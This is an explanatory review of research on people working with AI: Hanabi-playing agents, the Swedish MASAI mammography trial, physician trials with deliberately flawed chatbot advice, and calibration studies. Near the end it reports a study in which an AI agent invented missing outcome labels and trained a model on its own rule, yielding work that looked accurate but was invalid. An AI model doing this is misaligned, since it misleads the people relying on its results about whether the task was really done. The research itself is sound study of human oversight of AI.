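Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, in which 241 people played four games with each of two agents drawn from a pool of eight. The researchers had already measured how the agents behaved with one another, and they checked which of those measurements predicted people's ratings of teamwork.

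The score that a person and an agent achieved together weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent, with a correlation of 0.20 once the researchers left out an agent that moved at random. Two other measures predicted ratings better: the diversity of the agent's actions, at 0.30, and how closely one player's move was tied to the other's next move, at 0.33. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation in ratings and one of 0.30 for 9%, so most of the variation remains unexplained. More diversity is not always better, since its link with ratings disappears when the random agent, whose actions are the most diverse, is included. Siu and colleagues also expect that people would want a repetitive partner in a task such as manufacturing.

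Visible blunders hurt participants' opinion of the AI. Participants could press a button whenever a move looked questionable. Of the presses that came after the AI played a card, 43% followed a card that the information available to it showed would not fit. A one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discarded a card that the available information showed was playable was associated with a nine-point drop on a 35-point scale. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this more than about 0.5% of the time, so the data support a drop of at most four or five points.

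Some of the best-rated agents had learned to play through a method called Off-Belief Learning, which complicates the findings from 2021. People evidently don't object to learned partners as such. At the method's first level, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it takes each hint literally. Later levels build on this one in stages, which leaves little room for a private code to develop.

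The other complication is that the 2025 participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play about the same. The mix of participants may explain this. Most participants in 2021 called themselves experienced, and the novices in that group also rated the two agents about the same, while the 2025 participants came mainly from a general pool of volunteers. If so, mostly experienced players clearly prefer SmartBot.

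### A partner can be competent and still hard to predict

Other-Play's score of 24.1 when paired with a copy of itself measures its competence, not how well a human partner can predict its next move.

An AI can win a competitive game without anyone else understanding its moves. When the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, commentators mistook one of its best moves for an error, but the move still worked. In Hanabi, a hint works only if the partner responds to it correctly.

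Fukushima and colleagues give the clearest evidence that this affects results as well as feelings. They reanalysed games in which 228 people played with one or more of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do next. The third, called Outer, was designed to give informative hints, and its hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand (39%, against about 36% for the others). But when people responded to a hint by playing a card, the play failed 31% of the time after a hint from Outer and about 8% of the time after a hint from the others. Outer more often pointed to cards that were not yet playable, and people probably took its hints as suggestions to play those cards.

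According to joint activity theory, a good team needs mutual predictability, shared knowledge and the ability to redirect each other. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) drew on this theory in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. Their 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and a learned agent. On a six-point scale of cooperativeness, the students gave the person 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. On the question about predictability, the person and the rule-based agent both got 3.7, and the learned agent got 2.3.

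The learned agent's low marks can't show which quality it lacked. It had trained with only one partner program, and such agents tend to make more mistakes with anyone else, so it may have just played badly. The students also learned whether each partner was human right before they rated it. The tie is more informative, because the students still found the person more cooperative overall. Predictability matters, but people also want other things from a partner.

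### Where performance stands now

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play this game. Most of the models were from 2025. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people.

Newer models have improved on those results. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to two hours to write a program that plays Hanabi and improve it by testing it against itself. They then paired the programs with two kinds of unfamiliar partner. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had built the first kind, human-like test partners, for their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, using more than 147,000 games between people. The second was a bot that strictly follows conventions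 that human players have written down.

The table gives average scores, out of 25, from Chirra and colleagues. The hybrid is a neural network that learned by self-play while imitating a program written by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

| Player | With a copy of itself | With a separate training run | With human-like bots | With the convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
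| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid (GPT-6 Astra), conventions given | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-Belief Learning's Hanabi score falls from 24.1 to 5.2 only because its partner has changed. The hybrid scores at least 21.8 with every partner. The two-player games between people that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.4. That average may overstate how well people play, since a team that loses its third life gets zero and the sample contains no score below 13.

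These partners are simulated, though, so they don't react like the human players in 2021, some of whom got headaches or stopped giving hints because they saw no point. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

### Is it trust when so little is at stake?

A sceptic could say that none of this concerns trust, because a partner's failure cost the players almost nothing. In 2021 each participant received a $10 gift card, and the top scorer got another $50. In 2025 a one-point change in the average score was worth a dollar. Participants who said they "trusted" one agent more may have meant little more than that it annoyed them less.

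That is a fair criticism of the ratings, but what players did is harder to dismiss. A player who acts on a hint is relying on the partner, and a player who stops giving hints has stopped relying on the partner to use them. The games that Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed suggest that this reliance can be badly calibrated. People took similar risks with all three agents, playing cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing on the literal evidence. Yet 34% of plays failed with Outer, compared with 14% with the best of the other agents. Most participants had little chance to learn the difference, since more than half met only one of the agents and the median participant played two games.

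The game shows only how people rely on a partner they have just met when mistakes have minor consequences. With more to lose, they might tolerate a baffling partner that had a proven record of saving lives, or they might stop relying on it sooner.

### Whether explanations would help

Hanabi forbids players to talk about their cards, but colleagues at work can ask each other what they meant. Ross Allen, one of the researchers on both studies by Siu and colleagues, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that explanations might change the result completely. If players could ask the AI why it had made a move, he expected them to find its thinking odd but trust it, even though its decisions would be the same.

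If an explanation makes people trust a partner more without helping them predict what it will do, their trust may be poorly calibrated, because they have no more reason to depend on the partner than before. An experimenter could test for this by asking players to predict the agent's next few moves with and without its explanations.

Fluent reasons can be useless for prediction. When Hayler and colleagues had language models play the lamp game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro noted that nothing favoured either code, then decided that a lit lamp would usually mean a cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, judged it natural that a lit lamp meant a dog. Either explanation would satisfy most listeners, but the codes conflicted and the pair lost 10 points. GPT-5.2 also had no stable code of its own. As Alice, it had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told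 it that Bob was an identical copy. The rest of the time, it turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

Words seem to help more before the game starts. In the same study, when all the models received written general principles for coordination, they consistently removed the wall and took the guaranteed 5 points. In Hanabi, giving Claude Fable 5.1 the written conventions raised its score with the convention-following bot from 14.9 to 20.3. The conventions made no clear difference with the human-like bots, where the score fell from 19.3 to 18.2, a drop within the margin of error. Dizdarević and colleagues note that people mix and adapt the conventions as they play, so knowing the basic conventions may not be enough to follow a real player.

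Human players commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards. The participants in 2021 couldn't do either with Other-Play, but an office that brings in an AI system could. For example, staff who use one to review contracts need to know whether no comment on a clause means that the system checked it and found nothing wrong, or that it didn't check the clause.

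## Breast cancer screening that divides work by measured risk

Researchers in Sweden ran a large randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), in which radiologists and an AI system shared the work of breast cancer screening under a rule set in advance. The system gave each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

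### How the score divides the work

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may miss a cancer. The second reading finds few extra cancers for the time it takes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which the second reading added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries also have too few breast radiologists to sustain double reading.

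A second reading is most useful for mammograms where the first radiologist is most likely to have missed a cancer. The trial used an AI product called Transpara to estimate which mammograms these were, by scoring each one from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the marks only after looking at the image themselves. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

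Lång and colleagues' interim analysis shows how well the score separated the women by risk. It covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group, except 306 whose mammograms the system failed to score.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists found cancer about 74 times as often in exams with a risk score of 10 as in exams with lower scores. If a single radiologist misses the same share of cancers at every score, a second reading is also about 74 times as likely to catch a missed cancer in an exam scored 10 as in one scored lower.

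### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to the two groups. They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so a programme that misses fewer of them is more effective.

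The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of readings and false positives come from an earlier analysis of the same women, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

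| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

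Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false positives.

By the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number to find. Chance may account for some of the difference. The rest are cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening, or that would never have harmed the woman. Finding the first kind early may save lives, while finding the second leads to needless treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. The next screening round should show more clearly what explains the difference.

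Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer appear afterwards. Even with 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, the AI group's 338 detected cancers would have put its sensitivity at 78%.

### What non-inferiority means

The trial's main test was whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.2, so the procedure narrowly passed.

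The result is therefore good evidence that the procedure does not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. It does not show that the procedure lowers them, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The Lancet's press release, published by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless says that AI support reduces these diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately calls the 12% fall nonsignificant. The press release's claim about aggressive cancers calls for the same caution, because Gommers and colleagues report the counts of aggressive interval cancers, 43 with AI and 59 without, only as a description.

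The 20% margin is a value judgement. Lång and colleagues say they weighed interval cancers against workload when they chose it. With 93 interval cancers in the control group, the margin would have allowed about 19 more among some 53,000 women in exchange for nearly halving the reading workload. A country with plenty of radiologists might reasonably set a stricter margin, while one where women wait months for a result might readily accept 20%.

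### What the radiologists had to trust

In MASAI, a radiologist read every image and could recall any woman for further tests, whatever her score, so nobody had to rely on the AI to determine whether a particular woman had cancer. The programme used the AI to decide which images would benefit most from a second radiologist's reading. This arrangement could work even if the scores were wrong for many individual women, provided that cancers were much rarer at low scores.

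The radiologists did not simply defer to high scores either. The researchers flagged roughly the top 1% of mammograms as extra high risk and told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the interim analysis, the radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women flagged, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 as well would have raised total recalls by about a third. Any cancers the radiologists dismissed among those 301 would have come to light only later.

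Lång and colleagues expected the score to influence radiologists and hoped to benefit from it. Knowing how common cancer is in a batch of images should help radiologists raise fewer false alarms when it is rare and look harder when it is common. The danger is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They saw no sign of harm, because false positives did not rise. But that only rules out too much deference to high scores. Too much deference to low scores would lead to missed cancers, and the best evidence on those is the interval cancer result, which has a wide confidence interval.

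MASAI also tested several changes together. The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible scores and the marks on the images, so the trial cannot show which of these led radiologists to find more cancers.

### The record of other human-AI pairs

In most experiments on people working with AI, the AI instead recommends an answer and the person decides whether to accept it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments of this and other kinds, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

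On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference in Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between averages in standard deviations, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small effect by convention. The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), though Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies with this result.

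Who was better to begin with made a large difference. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

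Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. The type of task also mattered, with combinations showing losses on decisions (−0.27) and possible gains on creating content such as text or images (0.19, with an interval that includes zero). Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had given its answer, made no significant difference.

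The evidence doesn't quite show that MASAI succeeded where these experiments failed because it divided the work in advance. MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and by that standard the average combination in the meta-analysis also succeeded. No group in MASAI had its mammograms read by AI alone, so nobody knows whether the radiologists improved on what the AI could have done by itself. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether this approach helps. Dividing the work by measured performance is a sensible idea supported by one very good trial, but it needs more trials.

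Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found another possible reason for the poor average. A typical study gave participants one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on outcomes. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better partner alone (−0.31). When they got both, it tended to do better (0.30), although the range of plausible values included zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Still, it fits the idea that people need to learn whether the AI was right in order to calibrate their trust in it.

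MASAI's radiologists got some feedback, because the women they recalled had further tests. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers than the control group at the interim analysis and 29% more at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. Chance could also explain the change, since it depends on the cancers found after the interim count, 94 in the AI group and 59 in the control group.

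### Advice that repeats what a person already knows

Even accurate advice can mislead someone who has already considered the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who counts key test results twice because they don't realise that the AI's recommendation already reflects them.

Suppose a doctor at first thinks a patient is as likely as not to have a disease. A scan triples the odds of disease and a blood test divides them by four, which leaves odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of disease. An AI that has seen only the scan reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of disease. The report adds nothing new, because the doctor has already counted the scan. But if the doctor treats it as independent evidence, the odds become 9 to 4, or a 69% chance, and the diagnosis changes.

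Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. The same research group developed the idea further in a paper that MIT publicised in November, Kong, Lyu and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026). Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 is full weight. A person who ignores the overlap completely will do worse with the AI than alone if

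(strength of the AI's evidence) ÷ (strength of the person's evidence) < 1 − 2(1 − λ)/β.

With 90% overlap and full weight, the right-hand side is 0.8, so an AI does harm if it has less than 80% as much evidence as the person. With 50% overlap, the right-hand side is zero, so any AI helps. Giving the AI less weight also lowers the threshold, so trusting it somewhat too little can protect people who count shared evidence twice.

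The right-hand side can never exceed 1. In this model, an AI that is at least as well informed as the person cannot make that person perform worse than they would alone, though the AI might perform better alone. MIT's press release on WebWire, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, overstates the harm in saying that double-counting can make the pair perform worse than either partner alone. The harm is also small, since the formulas imply that at full weight the person loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

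Kong and colleagues tested the model on existing data from people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. People gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. At that weight, advice could do harm only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, so double-counting was not what limited people's accuracy. With GPT-4o, the main problem was that people trusted it too little. They accepted its answer in only 70% of disagreements and scored 85% with its help, while GPT-4o scored 88% alone.

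The overlap may well be larger in mammography, where the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. A radiologist who notices a lump and then sees a score of 10 should remember that the lump is probably why the score is high. This difficulty arises when the radiologist is shown the score, but not when the score is only used to assign a second reader, because then nobody has to combine the AI's evidence with their own.

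### What could change outside the trial

All the MASAI mammograms were taken in one region of Sweden on one make of X-ray machine, and the trial used one version of one AI product. The 16 radiologists worked at a single unit, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience. Those with less than two years' experience were not allowed to read alone in the AI group. A clinic with less experienced staff cannot assume it would get the same results.

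Other AI systems, and even other versions of this one, need separate testing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. The newer version is better, but a programme that adopts it will send different women to a second reader than the trial's version would. Local conditions also matter. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the cases differed enough from their earlier test data to require new score thresholds.

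Many Swedish regions have begun using AI support. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lång says that getting started mostly involves connecting the software to existing systems. Lång has also called for continuous monitoring, which will be harder than getting started.

Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI, and doctors in other settings sometimes accept wrong AI advice. Radiologists could also lose skill. MASAI could not test for this because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so they read without AI in about half their sessions. In routine use they would no longer get that practice.

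A decline in radiologists' attention would be hardest to notice on mammograms with low scores. Radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, or one per 100 hours of reading at 50 mammograms an hour. A radiologist who stopped looking carefully at these images would almost never learn of a mistake. A clinic could have a second radiologist reread a random sample, but even if 10,000 rereadings found nothing, the upper bound would be 0.3 missed cancers per 1,000 mammograms, more than the 0.2 per 1,000 that radiologists found in this group. Mixing in old mammograms with known cancers would show much sooner whether radiologists were still looking carefully.

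## Doctors trained to judge an AI's diagnoses

MASAI's radiologists read every image themselves, whatever score the AI gave it. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis gets a finished answer, usually with reasons, and has to decide whether to accept it. AI literacy is supposed to help with that decision. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and Ayesha Ali of Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan and their colleagues have run three randomised trials with doctors who had all taken a course on large language models. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

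In each trial, doctors had about 75 minutes to diagnose up to six patients from written descriptions. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the published plan for the second trial, explains the scoring. For each patient, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Every part earned points, so the score reflected the doctor's reasoning as well as the final answer.

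### Good advice raised scores

The group reported its first trial in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Of the 58 doctors who completed it, some could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as well as conventional resources, while the rest had only conventional resources. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

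An earlier American trial found almost no benefit. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, its 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is not a significant difference. It is unclear whether the course explains the better Pakistani result. The American trial did not train its doctors, but the Pakistani trial also used a newer model, its doctors had much more room to improve, and it had no untrained group for comparison.

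One way to account for the groups' different room for improvement is to compare the share of the possible gain each achieved. In Pakistan, GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who consulted it and about 39 points higher than those who did not. The doctors who consulted it therefore achieved 27.5 of the possible 39 points, or about 70%. The American doctors achieved 2 of a possible 16. The trained doctors evidently made far more use of the advice, but a doctor who copied GPT-4o's answers would have achieved the full gain. When the advice is mostly good, it is impossible to tell from a high score whether doctors judged it or just accepted it.

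There is some evidence that the doctors judged the AI's diagnoses. LUMS reports that doctors outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. Doctors need to recognise such cases to improve on the AI.

### What happened when half the advice was wrong

In the researchers' second trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors, each with 20 hours of training, judged six cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendation for each. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant"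 and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

| | Errors in three of six | No planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 73.3% | 84.9% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 76.1% | 90.5% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the three cases with flawed advice.

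The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, but some of it may come from the lack of good advice, which the comparison group had on the flawed cases. A doctor who spotted the error and ignored the recommendation would still have lacked that help, and would probably have scored lower as a result. In the first trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points, about as much as the estimated drop here. This comparison is rough, since doctors with unaltered GPT-4o averaged 71% in one trial and 85% in the other. But because the second trial had no group working without AI, its results can't distinguish doctors who were misled by the advice from doctors who simply got no help from it.

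Either way, the course did not prevent the loss. The doctors had conventional resources, an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and recent instruction in evaluating an AI's output. They still often failed to reach the right answer when the AI made errors they should have been able to identify.

### A warning light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes the third trial, in which the researchers changed what doctors saw on the screen. All 72 doctors had taken AI training and received the same six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests and, for each case, a confidence rating with a coloured light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors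 who did not see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the light worked. Three models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. If their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, the light was red. Above that level it was orange, and it turned green only if all three models were 100% confident. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 85% of the time and the models' ratings are 90%, 80% and 70%, the average is 80% and the light is red.

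This is better evidence about judgement than the second trial because both groups had the same advice. The difference must come from how they used it, so the trained doctors without the light could have used it better. But the overall average does not show whether red lights helped doctors reject bad advice or orange and green lights made them more willing to accept good advice. It also does not separate the effect of the light from the effect of the general accuracy figure.

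Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that telling people how confident an AI was made no significant difference. The light may have done better because two of the three ratings came from models that had not written the recommendation. But the light is only as reliable as the models that produce the ratings. Those models may detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own, since models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes. If they do, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

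### How much three planted errors can show

The trials were small, but the second trial's result is unlikely to be due to chance, because its confidence interval is far from zero. A bigger problem is that there were only three flawed recommendations, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Recruiting more doctors would not reduce that dependence. More obvious errors might have fooled almost nobody.

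Half of the recommendations were also wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate. A doctor who catches one error under those conditions has good reason to check the rest. Where errors are rare, doctors get fewer such warnings and may check less. The harm would also be hard to notice in a hospital's figures. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong and each wrong one lowered the score by 28 points, the average score would fall by only 1.4 points, even though one patient in 20 would have a doctor who had been given bad advice.

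*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of this kind use written cases. In a written case, somebody has already decided which findings to include. A doctor with a real patient has to choose what to ask and examine, and an early suggestion from an AI could steer those choices. But the doctor can also go back to the patient and check, so it is hard to say whether bad advice would do more or less damage in a real consultation.

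### People who rate their AI literacy highly

In the second trial, doctors decided when to consult the AI and when to check it. To do that well, people need to know roughly how well they are doing with the AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, with 246 people who used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. On average, they got 13.0 right, about three and a half more than an earlier sample that worked without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right.

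The second experiment in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* gives little support for the paper's claim that AI causes this overconfidence. Fernandes and colleagues recruited new groups with and without ChatGPT and promised extra pay for accurate estimates. People with ChatGPT did better on the problems, but both groups overestimated their scores by about the same amount, 3.8 points with ChatGPT and 3.9 without.

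People were also poor at telling which of their answers were right. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. A difference that small would be little help in deciding which answers to check.

People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, though they did no better on the problems. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The evidence is only a weak correlation, about 0.2 in both experiments. The correlation was even weaker for the questionnaire's questions about judging AI critically, and not significant for those about using it in practice.

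"Brings" also implies that AI literacy causes overconfidence, but there are other explanations. Participants rated their own literacy, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test scores. They also filled in the questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought they had done well with ChatGPT may have concluded that they understood AI. The researchers acknowledge the problem with self-ratings. To find out whether teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some people to a course and test everyone afterwards.

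### Learning calibration from an AI that understates its certainty

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether people can learn to judge their own certainty by watching an AI. When a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of their answers, they are right about 80% of the time. In the experiment, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the chance that each was a type of immature cell that can indicate cancer. At first, nearly half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly.

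They then practised on 100 images, seeing an AI's prediction after each estimate. The AI was right about 94% of the time. Everyone saw predictions from the same model, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw probabilities the researchers had corrected to match the model's accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only the predicted cell type.

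When the participants later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the overcautious probabilities were better calibrated. The typical gap between the chance they stated and how often they were right shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The likely reason is that near-certainty is justified for a model that is right 94% of the time, but a person who is right 70% of the time would be overconfident if they copied it.

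They learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells were difficult, and their accuracy improved by about as much as everyone else's. This would help with the kind of overconfidence that Fernandes and colleagues measured. It would do much less for a doctor with three good recommendations and three bad ones, who would become a little less sure about all six but still not know which to check. The test also took place in the same session as the practice, so the improvement may not last.

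### Knowing the subject

A course on AI might teach a doctor that a chatbot can sound confident and be wrong, but it does not teach the medical knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous suggestion. Suppose a chatbot suggests migraine for a patient with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck. To see the danger, the doctor has to know that these symptoms can mean bleeding around the brain.

An experiment with 27 radiologists shows how much such knowledge matters. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave the radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

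| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, veterans were right more than twice as often as beginners, though still less than half the time. Because the two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were good, a hospital that looked only at routine results could conclude that the AI had made experience unnecessary.

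Doctors who gain most from an AI's advice may also be most at risk when that advice is bad. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved less experienced doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

The same problem is harder with AI agents, because a person has to judge a whole piece of work instead of one suggestion. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a technology company spend 30 minutes on a data-science task with an AI agent, thinking aloud as they worked. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data did not record who had left, a fact stated in the instructions.

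Left to itself, the agent made up the missing information and then trained a model to predict it. For instance, an agent might label employees who work short hours and send few messages as having left, then train a model to predict departures from hours and messages. The model would match these labels nearly every time because it only has to rediscover the agent's own rule, but this accuracy wouldn't show whether it can predict who really leaves. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 (four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices) had this flaw in their work, and none of them noticed it.

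The 13 people who let the agent build the model completed 68% of the required work on average, while the six who directed it closely completed 27%. Ma and colleagues say that those who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for this is weaker. The people who delegated met 52% of the validity criteria and those who directed the agent met 62%, a small gap in such a small group. Validity also did not differ significantly between participants who understood their finished work well and those who did not. The researchers describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

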